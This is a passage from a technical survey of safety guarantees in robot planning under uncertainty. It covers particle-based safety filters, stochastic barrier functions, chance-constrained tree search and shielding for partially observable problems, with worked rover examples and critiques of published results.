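A mission risk of 5% over 20 intervals allows a risk of $1 - 0.95^{1/20} \approx 0.256\%$ per interval, for which the conformal lemma requires at least 390 particles. With exactly 390, the filter may not exclude any of them. The paper's misprinted formula allows 13.9% per interval, for which 7 particles would seem to be enough.

Adding the interval risks instead of multiplying them gives a limit of 0.25% and a minimum of 399 particles. The 8,000 particles on the hardware platform are far more than either method requires, provided they are independent draws from the true belief.

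### Copies are not new evidence

Resampling duplicates particles. Suppose 1,000 particles are spread over a large area and a precise measurement is compatible with only two of them. After resampling, the robot still has 1,000 particles but only two different states. Random motion then spreads the copies a little. Under the lemma, they would count as 1,000 independent draws and allow a limit of 0.1%, even though they contain hardly more information than two draws.

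Vahs and colleagues assume that the particles are independent, and acknowledge that this holds only in the limit of infinitely many particles. They use low-variance resampling, which spreads its draws evenly and so makes them dependent, and they mention independent resampling as an alternative. However, independent draws from two surviving states would still come from the wrong distribution. In *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces*, Vahs and Tumova (2023) addressed this error more directly with cautious estimates of the conditional value at risk that allow for a mismatch between the particles and the true posterior.

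### Controls chosen from the same particles

The conformal argument has a gap even when the particles are independent. The lemma requires the true state to be exchangeable with the particles, but the filter chooses its control to protect the particles and can't do the same for the true state, which is unknown. The published proof also takes the particles' paths to be independent because each has its own noise. This doesn't follow, because the control affects every path and depends on all the particles.

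A control can look safer than it is when the same particles are used to choose it and to check it. For example, suppose a robot among scattered obstacles has 100 possible controls, each with a true risk of 1%. A given control harms none of 390 particles with probability $0.99^{390} \approx 0.02$. If the results for different controls are independent, the probability that at least one of the 100 harms no particles is 0.87. The filter would accept that control under the limit of 0.256%, although its true risk is about four times as high.

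How much this matters depends on the problem. In Lightdark, a control moves the true state and all the particles by the same distance along a line with danger at one end. Only the small random disturbances can change their order, so the true state is still equally likely to have any rank and the lemma applies. In a plane with several obstacles, a control can favour some states over others. The filter can also react to each particle's simulated noise but not to the noise that affects the real robot.

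Natraj and colleagues avoid the problem in a different setting, where the robot's true dynamics are unknown. For each of many practice problems, they consider all controls that solve it according to the model and measure the largest distance between the predicted and true paths. A conformal bound on this distance covers all these controls at once, so the planner can choose among them afterwards. In practice they test only finitely many controls, so the guarantee is again approximate.

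A similar correction is possible for particles if the robot chooses from $K$ controls fixed in advance and accepts one only if it harms no particle. A control with a true risk above $q$ passes with probability at most $(1-q)^N$, so the probability that any such control passes is at most $K(1-q)^N$. Summing over all values of $q$ bounds the average risk of the chosen control by roughly

$$\frac{1 + \ln K}{N}$$

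For one control this is about $1/N$, in line with the conformal lemma. For 100 controls and a limit of 0.256%, the robot needs about 2,200 independent particles instead of 390. That is still well below 8,000, but the bound doesn't cover a quadratic program, which chooses from a continuous range of controls.

### Barrier functions under random motion

Step 4 relies on a barrier function that would keep the robot safe if it knew its state, which is a demanding assumption when disturbances are random. Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) stated that two kinds of barrier function keep a randomly disturbed system safe with probability one. A zeroing barrier function $h$ falls to zero at the boundary of the safe set, and a reciprocal barrier function, such as $B = 1/h$, grows to infinity there.

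Stochastic zeroing control barrier functions do not guarantee safety with probability one. Clark and Fan (2023) give a simple counterexample in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. A particle moves at random along a line with no control, and the safe set is $x \ge 0$. With $h(x) = x$, the average change in $h$ is zero, which satisfies the condition that it be at least $-h$. But a particle that starts at 1 crosses zero within one unit of time with probability 0.32, and it eventually crosses with probability one.

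The original proof for reciprocal functions had the same flaw, but So and colleagues proved the result another way. The reciprocal condition differs in requiring a push away from the boundary that gets ever stronger as the system approaches it. If the push divided by the noise variance grows like $1/h$ with a factor of at least ½, the system never reaches the boundary. If it grows only like $1/\sqrt h$ and the noise doesn't fade, the system has some probability of getting out.

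The counterexample doesn't affect the 2026 filter, because it uses reciprocal functions. The 2023 Gaussian filter uses a zeroing function, but it is also unaffected because the mean and covariance change deterministically between measurements. The 2025 filter for moving objects uses a corrected zeroing condition from So and colleagues.

However, *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) points out that the controls must be unbounded at the boundary, which no real motor can provide. This hardly matters in Lightdark, where the noise has a strength of 0.01, because a robot with its speed limited to 10 can meet the condition up to a distance of 0.00001 from the unsafe region. A fixed control rate causes a larger error. At 50 controls a second, the noise alone moves the robot by about 0.0014 before the filter can respond.

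### Particles that need opposite controls

All the particles share one control, so protecting one can endanger another. Suppose a robot in a corridor controls its velocity, and its belief includes one particle 0.1 m from the left wall and another 0.1 m from the right wall. The noise strength is 0.04, as in Antenna. With $B = 1/h$, the simplest barrier condition lets $B$ rise at a rate of at most $h$. This requires the robot to move away from a wall whenever a particle is less than 0.2 m from it. The robot would have to move left and right at once, so the quadratic program has no solution.

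The theorem of Vahs and colleagues assumes that a solution always exists. A less strict barrier condition would allow a solution in this example, but particles even closer to the walls would again leave no solution. Dropping the worst particles helps only if one of the walls has few of them nearby. A robot that uses this filter therefore needs a backup behaviour for when the program has no solution.

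The remaining assumption, that a measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe, conflicts with the group's 2023 calculation, in which a measurement makes a Gaussian belief at the safety limit unsafe with a probability of 9%. Vahs and colleagues report that they never saw this happen in their 2026 simulations and experiments, but this does not bound its probability. A designer could instead allow for it. If each measurement makes a safe belief unsafe with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the risk in an interval that starts from a safe belief is at most $\bar\delta$, then the risk of a mission with $M$ intervals is at most $M(\varepsilon + \bar\delta)$. To keep this bound within 5% over 20 intervals, $\varepsilon + \bar\delta$ can be at most 0.25%.

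## Forward search under probability constraints

A safety filter corrects one action at a time, so it cannot find a longer but safer route. Forward search simulates many possible futures from the machine's current belief and uses them to compare plans. It evaluates only the beliefs that these simulations reach, so it needs no grid over the belief space. However, it checks the safety limit only on the sampled futures, and a guarantee for all the others needs a separate argument.

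### Growing a tree from the current belief

The search builds a tree with the current belief at its root. Each branch is an action followed by an observation, and leads to the resulting belief. A complete tree is far too large to build. With 5 actions and 20 observations, every belief has 100 successors, so the tree has $10^{20}$ beliefs at depth ten.

Monte Carlo tree search explores only the promising parts. It repeatedly simulates a run from the root, and at each node $h$ it picks the action with the highest score

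$$Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(h)}{n(h,a)}}$$

Here $Q(h,a)$ is the average result of earlier runs that took action $a$ at this node, $n$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. After each run, the search updates the averages on the way back to the root. When time runs out, the machine carries out the best action at the root, makes a real observation and starts a new search.

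Continuous observations, such as distance readings, never repeat exactly, so every run would open a new branch at the first step and the tree would never get deeper. Progressive widening limits the number of observations below an action to about $k\,n^\alpha$ after $n$ visits, and the remaining runs reuse existing branches. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an action has 10 observations after 100 visits and 100 after 10,000.

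*Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) explains why some well-known planners, such as POMCP, fail with continuous observations. At each branch of the search tree, these planners keep only the simulated states that produced exactly that branch's observation. With continuous readings there is only one such state, so the planner assumes that the next reading will reveal the machine's true state. Interpolation on a grid leads to the same kind of overconfidence. Newer planners keep all the simulated states and weight them, as a particle filter does.

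### What a finite sample can miss

Lim and colleagues treat the weighted particle belief as the state of a new, fully observed problem. They prove that the best achievable values in this problem are close to those in the original one with high probability. In the proof, a search with $C$ particles per belief and $C$ sampled successors per action estimates every value to within $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

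$$C = \max\left\{ \left(\frac{4Vd}{\lambda}\right)^2,\; \frac{64V^2}{\lambda^2}\left(D \ln \frac{24\,|A|^{(D+1)/D}\, V^2 D}{\lambda^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right) \right\}$$

where $V$ is the largest possible value, $D$ the number of steps, $|A|$ the number of actions and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The number of hidden states does not appear, which is the theoretical case for sampling in large problems.

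The constant $d$ limits how many times more likely a sequence of observations can be under one history of states than on average. For the rover, it is 6.8 after one alarm (0.9/0.132) and about 18 after two. A very precise sensor makes $d$ very large because very few simulated histories fit its readings.

The formula requires far more particles than any planner uses. With $V = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, five actions, ten steps and $d = 10$, it takes about 107 million particles to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The planners described below use 200 or 500 in their experiments. An error of 0.1 would also be too large for a 5% risk limit.

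Small risks can disappear from a particle belief. If the true probability of being unsafe is 0.25%, a sample of 500 independent particles has a 29% chance of containing no unsafe particles. A planner that counts unsafe particles would then calculate a risk of zero.

### Limits on expected cost

The usual way to search under a limit on expected cost is to subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, and to raise $\lambda$ while the estimated cost is above the limit. The constraint is guaranteed to hold only once both the search and $\lambda$ have converged, so an action chosen earlier may break it.

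Exploration adds another error, because the search averages risk over every action it has tried, including dangerous ones that the machine would never carry out. Suppose a move leads to a place where the machine can continue with either no risk or a 50% risk of a crash. If a fifth of the simulated runs try the dangerous option, the search records a 10% risk for the move, although the real risk is zero if the machine takes the safe option.

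A planner that replans partway through may abandon its original plan, even if that plan was exactly optimal. In the cave problem, Ho and colleagues found that the optimal plan enters tunnel A after a report of rocks, because the cost limit applies to the average. They also studied replanning in a simplified version, where the rover can commit to tunnel B at once for an expected reward of 10, or start towards A and get the report. The original plan starts towards A, with an expected reward of 12, but after a report of rocks, a new plan with the same cost limit switches to B. A near-optimal planner called CGCP earned 12.00 on average when it kept to its original plan, but it broke the limit in 51% of runs. When it replanned at every step, it never broke the limit but earned only 6.12, less than the 10 expected from committing to B at the start.

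The recursive remedy tracks the remaining budget $d_t$, which starts at the cost limit and changes with each action:

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma}$$

where $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of action $a_t$. From every belief the plan reaches, its expected future cost must be at most $d_t$. This makes the current plan consistent with later ones. Ho and colleagues also prove that some optimal plan never needs to choose at random, provided that any plan meets the limits. An ordinary constrained POMDP may need a coin toss between a plan that is too costly and one that is not.

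The search algorithm ARCS found plans that met every recursive limit in all six test problems. CGCP's plans broke the recursive limit in 36% to 75% of runs, although they mostly satisfied the original constraint. The loss of reward with ARCS varied by problem. In one rock-sampling problem it earned 11.77 compared with CGCP's 11.98, but in a larger one it earned 6.61 compared with 10.78.

If ARCS finishes, its plan provably meets the limits and is close to optimal. It may never finish, but if the designer stops it early, it reports the number of steps for which the limits are guaranteed to hold. With a remaining budget of 5, a cost of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.95, the guarantee covers 5 steps.

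### Execution risk

For a chance constraint, the search has to calculate execution risk, as Santana and colleagues define it, instead of a sum of costs. Splitting failures into those that have happened by the current step and those that come later gives a recursion for this risk.

Let $r(b)$ be the probability that belief $b$ gives to unsafe states, and $e(b)$ the execution risk of a plan from $b$. With probability $r(b)$ the machine has failed already. Otherwise it is in one of the safe states, so the planner removes the unsafe states from the belief and rescales the rest. From this safe part, the next action leads to observation $o$ with probability $\tilde P(o)$ and to the belief $\tilde b_o$. Therefore

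$$e(b) = r(b) + \big(1 - r(b)\big) \sum_o \tilde P(o)\, e(\tilde b_o)$$

At the last step, $e(b) = r(b)$.

Take a rover that starts out certainly safe and advances twice, whatever the alarm does. After an alarm, it has already failed with probability 0.273, and otherwise it faces another 4% risk:

$$e(\text{alarm}) = 0.273 + 0.727 \times 0.04 \approx 0.302$$

After silence, the same calculation gives $0.0046 + 0.9954 \times 0.04 \approx 0.0444$. The total is $0.132 \times 0.302 + 0.868 \times 0.0444 \approx 0.0784$, which equals $1 - 0.96^2$, as it should. If the planner did not remove the unsafe part, it would count failures at the first advance a second time and get $0.04 + 0.0784 = 0.1184$.

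The recursion also exposes a weakness of chance constraints. Suppose the limit is 5% and the rover should advance as often as possible. After the first advance, it can react to the alarm:

| Second advance | Execution risk |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.0400 |
| Only after an alarm | 0.0438 |
| Only after silence | 0.0746 |
| Always | 0.0784 |

The best plan within the limit advances again only after an alarm, when the rover has most reason to stop. This second advance adds little to the average risk because alarms are rare and a rover that has already failed cannot fail again. Ho and colleagues found similar behaviour with expected costs instead of chance constraints.

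According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, Santana and colleagues' planner, RAO\*, partly corrects this by applying the chance constraint from every belief in the tree where the plan continues. With a 5% limit, such a rule excludes the plan above. But it also excludes the first advance if another decision follows, because the risk after an alarm is 27% even if the rover then stops.

RAO\* searches for an optimal plan over a fixed number of steps and uses a lower bound on execution risk to discard branches early. The rover calculation shows how this can work when only the root has a risk limit. The alarm branch contributes a risk of at least $0.132 \times 0.273 = 0.036$, which leaves at most 0.014 for the silent branch. Dividing by that branch's probability of 0.868 gives a limit of 1.6%. A second advance after silence has a risk of 4.4%, so the planner can discard it without searching further.

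Zhitnikov and Indelman object that this test is necessary but not sufficient, so the planner still has to calculate the risk of plans that pass. The test saves work, and a completed search gives an exact answer, but only for problems with finitely many states, actions and observations. Santana and colleagues tested RAO\* on restoring power supplies and on autonomous science agents. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), by Huang, Jasour and colleagues, extended it to driving. Their planner computes a library of manoeuvres in advance and looks up safe sequences as the traffic changes.

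Chance constraints make search hard even when the state is fully observable. In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) point out that the best action in a state depends on how much risk the rest of the plan takes. Earlier methods therefore needed strong heuristics or handled at most millions of states. Ayton and Williams developed a Monte Carlo search for larger problems.

### A limit on every belief in the tree

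Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, avoid averaging over observations. They require every belief in the tree, predicted or posterior, to give the safe states at least a chosen probability. Their planner keeps an ordinary particle belief for calculating rewards and a separate one for checking safety. A simulated run has these steps:

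1. The planner removes the unsafe particles from the safety belief and resamples the others to restore the original number.
2. It picks an action and moves all the particles, which gives the predicted beliefs.
3. If progressive widening allows a new branch, it samples an observation and calculates the posterior beliefs.
4. If either the predicted or the posterior safety belief breaks the limit, it deletes the action and everything below it. It also subtracts the deleted runs from the averages and visit counts of all the nodes above.
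5. Otherwise it adds the new belief to the tree and estimates its value with a short simulation, which tests its own actions for safety one step ahead.

The corrections in step 4 solve the problem of averaging over dangerous actions. In a test with a robot vacuum cleaner, the planner CPFT-DPW, which uses a penalty on cost, never reached the goal because it moved as far as possible from the forbidden area. The new planner ended at a mean squared distance of 57 from the goal, compared with 830 for CPFT-DPW. Neither planner entered the forbidden area in 70 runs.

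Step 1 assumes that a robot that is still working must have been safe so far. This makes sense for collisions. In a map with many tiny obstacles, the version without this step deleted every action, including standing still, because it kept particles that were already inside obstacles. But the rover may be unsafe without detecting it. If its planner removed the unsafe particles after every step, it would ignore risk that the rover has already accumulated.

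The removal also means that the limit applies to each step separately. With a required probability of 0.8, the robot collided in 28 of 70 runs in a second test with obstacles. This is consistent with the limit, because 20 steps that are each safe with probability 0.8 would all be safe only 1.2% of the time.

Checking the predicted belief makes a large difference when the tree contains few observations. The table shows results for a robot that pushes a puck to a goal without touching a forbidden edge. Each setting had 20 runs, and unsafe particles were not removed.

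| Required probability of being safe | Predicted belief checked | Runs without a collision | Puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | no | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | no | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, the robot collided in 80% of runs even though the planner required complete safety after every observation it had sampled. This check on sampled posteriors can miss unsafe particles because an observation from a safe state can remove them all, and a small sample may contain only such observations. The predicted belief still includes the unsafe particles because it is computed before the observation.

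When the search stops, every belief it has sampled is guaranteed to meet the limit. Zhitnikov and Indelman call this anytime safety, but it applies only to the search tree, not to all possible observations. As with their earlier algorithm, the planner rejects the rover's "advance" action only after sampling an alarm, so further search can rule out an action that was previously acceptable.

In the limit of infinite search, every observation counts, however unlikely, so every action might eventually turn out to be unsafe if the motion errors or the starting belief were unbounded. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore require both to be bounded. They prove that the search converges to the best value that satisfies the constraint, and that the probability of a large error falls exponentially with a power of the number of visits. The proof treats the particle filter as deterministic, so it doesn't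 cover the errors that Lim and colleagues analysed. It also leaves out the short simulations in step 5, which the experiments used.

The new planner can be safer than CPFT-DPW but collect less reward. In a test where a robot had to settle in a narrow interval between a cliff and a pit, each planner had only 15 simulated runs per decision. CPFT-DPW crashed in 16 of 70 trials and the new planner in none, but the new planner's average reward was lower, at −115 compared with −76. This result contradicts Zhitnikov and Indelman's claim that their approach constantly finds better actions than the baseline.

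### Learning to predict failure

Simulating every future to its end is slow, so ConstrainedZero, the planner of Moss and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate outcomes beyond the search tree. The network takes the mean and standard deviation of a belief and predicts a good action, the expected reward and the probability of failing later. It learns from simulated missions in which each belief is labelled 1 if a failure followed and 0 otherwise. The mean and standard deviation can hide a danger, because a belief with two separate peaks, one of them on an obstacle, can have the same values as a belief with a single broad peak.

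At each node, the planner combines the immediate failure probability $p$ with the predicted later one $p'$:

$$p + \delta(1-p)\,p'$$

The factor $\delta$ can reduce the weight of later failures. With $\delta = 1$ and $p = p' = 0.04$, the formula gives 0.0784, the correct risk for two advances. Moss and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that present and later failures are independent. It is exact if $p'$ is the risk for a rover that has not failed yet. If $p'$ also includes rovers that have already failed, then $p'$ is 0.0784 and the formula gives 0.115, which is too high.

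The search prefers actions whose estimated risk $F$ is below a threshold $\Delta$. This threshold starts at the designer's target $\Delta_0$ and changes after each visit:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \eta\,(\text{err} - \Delta_0)$$

where err is 1 if the latest action's estimated risk was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. With a 1% target, each increase is 99 times as large as each decrease. The planner also keeps $\Delta$ between the lowest and highest risks it has found at the node, so at least one action always qualifies. If every available action carries a 4% risk, the threshold rises to at least 4% and the machine carries on. A designer who wants it to stop or call for help in such a case has to add that behaviour separately.

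Moss and colleagues cite a proof by Gibbs and Candès that the threshold converges to the target. The update rule implies something else. Without the clipping, adding up the updates over $n$ visits gives

$$\text{average err} - \Delta_0 = \frac{\Delta_n - \Delta_{\text{start}}}{\eta\, n}$$

The right-hand side goes to zero, so in the long run the estimated risk exceeds the threshold in a share $\Delta_0$ of visits. This share describes the planner's estimates during the search, not how often the machine fails. With the clipping, the long-run result no longer follows.

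The evidence for ConstrainedZero is therefore experimental. In Lightdark, a robot must find a well-lit area to locate itself and then stop at the goal; stopping anywhere else is a failure. In the aircraft problem, a failure means being within 50 metres of another aircraft's altitude at closest approach, and the system should also avoid unnecessary alerts. In the carbon storage problem, the operator decides where to drill and how to inject carbon dioxide, and any leak is a failure. The table gives the failure rate and, after the slash, the average reward over 100 runs.

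| Planner | Lightdark (target 1%) | Aircraft (target 1%) | Carbon storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1% / 13.07 | 0% / −0.74 | 5% / 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66% / 27.47 | 3% / −1.00 | 69% / 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1% / 1.86 | 32% / 0.00 | 100% / 6.87 |
| Network's action, no search | 1% / 12.88 | 0% / −0.86 | 6% / 2.45 |
| Lowest predicted failure | 80% / 0.05 | 0% / −1.62 | 0% / 0.00 |

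ConstrainedZero met all three targets in these runs. The results show that it is far safer than most of the alternatives, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1% target. One failure in 100 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of over 4%, and zero failures are compatible with a rate of nearly 3%.

The poor results with a fixed threshold are surprising, because a fixed threshold seems stricter. This may be because the published rule multiplies an action's score by 0 if its risk is above the threshold. When every action is too risky, all the scores are 0 and no longer distinguish between the actions.

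The network's own choice of action does almost as well as the full search, so most of the benefit comes from training. In the last row, always taking the action with the lowest predicted risk led to failure in 80% of Lightdark runs, which is a reason for caution about the failure predictions.

Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, a planner that deducts a penalty for each failure. On Lightdark they tried penalties from 10 to 1,000, and none gave as good a combination of safety and reward as ConstrainedZero did.

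### The worst part of the belief

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) gives severe failures more weight by replacing the expected cost of each step with its conditional value at risk over the worst share $\alpha$ of the belief. The rest of the planner stays the same because the total is still an expected sum over the steps.

Suppose an unsafe state has a cost of 100 and $\alpha = 0.1$. After one advance, the unsafe states make up 0.04 of the belief, or 40% of its worst tenth. The average cost over that tenth is 40, compared with an expected cost of 4 over the whole belief. After an alarm, the unsafe states fill the worst tenth and the average is 100, the same as if the rover were certainly unsafe. The measure therefore has the same value for all beliefs whose unsafe probability exceeds $\alpha$. Below $\alpha$, with only two possible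 costs, it has the same effect as using the expected cost with a penalty ten times as large. It is more useful when costs vary widely.

Earlier methods apply the conditional value at risk (CVaR) to the total cost of a run or, at each step, to the value of the next belief. The second version, iterated CVaR, has error bounds that can grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$ with every step. Pariente and Indelman prove that this factor enters only once in their method. Their bound on the sampling error doesn't depend on $\alpha$, because the planner calculates the immediate cost exactly from its particles.

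These bounds are still uninformative for a search of realistic size. For a ten-step plan with 100 sampled successors per belief and 95% confidence, they allow a sampling error of up to 26 times the range of a single step's cost. The plan's total cost can vary by only 11 times that range, so the bound excludes no possible error, even though such a search would already need about $10^{20}$ beliefs. The experiments also used Monte Carlo tree searches with 200 particles, not the exhaustive sampling that the theorems cover.

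In the experiments, each planner had four seconds per decision and completed 500 runs per problem. The table shows the average number of dangerous encounters per run for three versions of the tree-search planner POMCPOW.

| Problem | Expected cost | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightdark | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Laser tag | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
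| Pac-Man | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The benefit is clearest in laser tag. Each step in a danger area brings a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 or a loss of 90 with probability 0.1. The average is zero, so a planner that uses expected cost does not penalise entering the area.

In the pushing task, the object has to pass close to an obstacle. The new version had the fewest collisions but reached the goal in only 33% of runs, compared with 64% for expected cost and 71% for iterated CVaR. A designer can change this balance through $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ does not limit the probability of failure. The method makes dangerous actions less attractive but never forbids them, so it does not guarantee any particular level of safety, even after an infinite search.

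### Certain bounds from an unfinished search

Another approach is to account for the futures that the search has not explored. In 2023, Barenboim and Indelman derived deterministic bounds that do this for POMDPs with finitely many states and observations. The bounds limit how far a plan based on a subset of states and observations can be from the optimum, and they hold with certainty whenever the search stops. Offline solvers can also compute upper and lower bounds, but this method computes them only for the tree below the current belief.

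The principle applies to execution risk. Suppose the rover plans to advance once and to advance again only if the alarm stays silent. The search has explored only the silent branch, which has a probability of 0.868 and an execution risk of 0.0444, and so contributes 0.0386 to the plan's risk. The unexplored alarm branch has a probability of 0.132 and a risk between 0 and 1, so the plan's total risk is between 0.0386 and 0.1706. A designer can already reject the plan if the limit is 3%, or accept it if the limit is 20%. For a 5% limit, the search must also explore the alarm branch, which gives the exact risk of 0.0746.

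These bounds require exact branch probabilities, which a planner that only draws samples doesn't have. They also fail for continuous sensors, because any single reading has probability zero and exploring a finite number of readings leaves the interval at 0 to 1. A planner could instead group the readings into ranges and choose actions by range. This would discretise the observations, but the planner could still calculate the belief after each range without rounding it.

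## Guarantees when the belief may be wrong

Suppose the rover's alarm misses danger 30% of the time, but its software still uses 10%. After one advance and a silence, the rover calculates a 0.0046 probability of being unsafe, while the correct value is 0.012/0.876 ≈ 0.0137. It then predicts a risk of 0.044 for a second advance and carries on, although the correct prediction is 0.053, over the 5% limit.

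A belief can be wrong because the transition probabilities are wrong, the sensor is worse than the designer assumed, or the software only approximates Bayes' rule. In the first two cases, even an exact calculation without a grid gives a wrong belief. The designer can rely only on which events are possible, replace each doubtful probability with a range, or measure how often the finished system fails.

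### Relying only on what is possible

Almost-sure safety depends only on which probabilities are zero. The rover's alarm can stay silent on both safe and unsafe ground whether it misses danger 10% or 30% of the time, so the rover's belief support is the same in both cases. In general, a state has non-zero probability after an update exactly when the action can lead to it from some state in the old support and it can produce the observation. The new support therefore depends only on the old support, the action and the observation.

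A system with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ supports. The rover that must enter one of two tunnels, exactly one of which is blocked, has the three supports "left blocked", "right blocked" and "either". Junges and colleagues call a support winning if some policy from there never reaches an unsafe state and reaches the goal with probability one. The rover wins from "left blocked" and "right blocked" by entering the open tunnel. It can't win from "either", because neither tunnel is safe in both cases. If it can first inspect a tunnel with a perfect sensor, "either" becomes winning too.

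A winning region is a set of winning supports. The shield of Junges and colleagues permits an action only if every support that may follow lies in the region. They also require each support in the region to have an action that leads only to supports in the region, so the shield always permits at least one action. Barrier filters don't automatically have this property.

This finite description is exact for almost-sure requirements. A plan has zero probability of disaster exactly when no possible sequence of events leads to one. If the goal also stays reachable from every support, a machine that keeps trying reaches it with probability one, however small its chance at each attempt. But supports can't be used to check a 5% limit on risk, because a rover that is unsafe with probability 0.001 can have the same support as one that is unsafe with probability 0.9.

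The designer still needs a correct list of possible events. If the list leaves out a skid that can happen, the support may exclude the rover's true state. If the only aim is to avoid danger, listing events that never happen just makes the plan more cautious. But if the rover must reach a goal, it may never get there, because the plan may have it wait for one of those events.

### Finding a winning region

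Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, point out that deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. However, policies with little memory often suffice, and the paper's algorithm searches for these using a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

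Junges and colleagues run searches of this kind repeatedly. The solver finds a simple policy and the supports from which that policy wins. The algorithm then treats those supports as additional goals and searches again, so that many simple policies combine into a complicated one. It stores only the largest winning supports, because any smaller set of states within a winning support is also winning. Every support the algorithm finds is winning, though it may miss some.

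They tested 12 grid-world problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. The repeated search finished on all 12, including one with 816 states and about $8 \times 10^{25}$ supports, which took 753 seconds. A standard model checker that worked on all the supports finished on only three.

A shielded machine could stay safe forever without making progress. Junges and colleagues prove that it also reaches the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, as a policy with some randomness does. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) has a similar result for a policy that picks uniformly among the allowed actions. In simulations, shielded robots that moved at random reached their targets but took many steps.

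A shield is particularly useful in reinforcement learning, where a machine without one would learn about danger by running into it. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that a shield kept the machine safe during training and could also speed up learning and improve the final policy. In their experiments, the trained policy stayed safe even after they switched the shield off, but safety is guaranteed only while the shield is on.

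### Four shields for tree search

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, added winning regions to the tree-search planner POMCP. They compared four shields, combining two ways of computing the region with two ways of using it. A centralised shield uses one region for the whole model. For a factored shield, they divided the model into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed a winning region for each, working backwards from the room with the goal. The ways into one room's winning region become goals for the neighbouring rooms.

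With pruning, the planner removes forbidden actions only at the root of the search tree, before the search starts, while with backtracking it also removes them wherever they occur in a simulated future.

The table gives the average reward over ten runs and, for the planner without a shield, the average number of visits to unsafe states.

| Problem | States | No shield: reward / unsafe visits | Centralised, pruning | Centralised, backtracking | Factored, pruning | Factored, backtracking |
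|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (9) | 82 | 974 / 1.9 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel (9, 6) | 470 | 742 / 40.0 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel (12, 8) | 1,081 | −199 / 192.1 | timed out | timed out | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample (6, 3) | 4,157 | 1,001 / 0.7 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocksample (9, 6) | 1.2 million | 1,008 / 1.9 | timed out | timed out | −119 | 540 |

None of the shielded planners visited an unsafe state. Backtracking achieved higher reward than pruning in every row. With pruning, the planner estimates an action's value from simulations that include moves the shield will later forbid, so it can reach states where only slow or low-reward moves remain.

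The factored shields handled the largest problems, for which computing the centralised region took more than the permitted hour. Their regions can be smaller than the centralised one, because they can miss safe plans that go back into an earlier room. The comparison with the unshielded planner is less informative, because in the Obstacle problem the penalty for a collision was 5 and the reward for reaching the target was 1,000, which gave that planner little incentive to avoid collisions.

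POMCP represents the belief by particles, which can miss unlikely states. The shield then checks a support that omits those states, so its guarantee does not cover them. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for pruning and recommend a large particle set, but backtracking has the same problem because it also checks only the particles that the search has generated. A planner could avoid the problem by tracking the exact support alongside the particles, which takes one yes-or-no entry per state and is feasible even for 1.2 million states.

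### From labelled data to a set of beliefs

A designer who accepts some risk needs probabilities, but can give each one as a range. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use such ranges for machines that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. They assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly and estimates the sensor's error rates from labelled data (readings from known states).

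Suppose engineers put the rover on unsafe ground 20 times, and the alarm fails to sound twice. The estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for any sample size, runs from 1.2% to 31.7%. If the false-alarm rate is known exactly, this interval puts the rover's probability of being unsafe after one advance with no alarm between 0.0006 and 0.0145. In the worst case, a second advance would raise that probability to 0.054, so a shield with a 5% limit has to block the advance. With 20 misses in 200 tests, the interval shrinks to about 6% to 15%, and the worst case falls to 0.047, so the shield can allow the second advance.

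A sensor with many possible readings needs many intervals, and the guarantee requires all of them to be correct. With 16 states and 16 readings, there are 256 intervals. To be 95% confident in the whole set, the designer can allow each interval a failure probability of only 0.05/256 ≈ 0.0002, which makes the intervals wider.

Each combination of error rates within the intervals gives a different posterior, so the machine has to track a set of beliefs. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler shape that records a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After every action and observation, the shield computes new bounds by linear programming. Bayes' rule is not linear, because it multiplies two unknowns and divides by a sum of such products. The method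 therefore replaces the products with linear inequalities that allow a slightly larger set of values, and removes the division by rescaling the variables.

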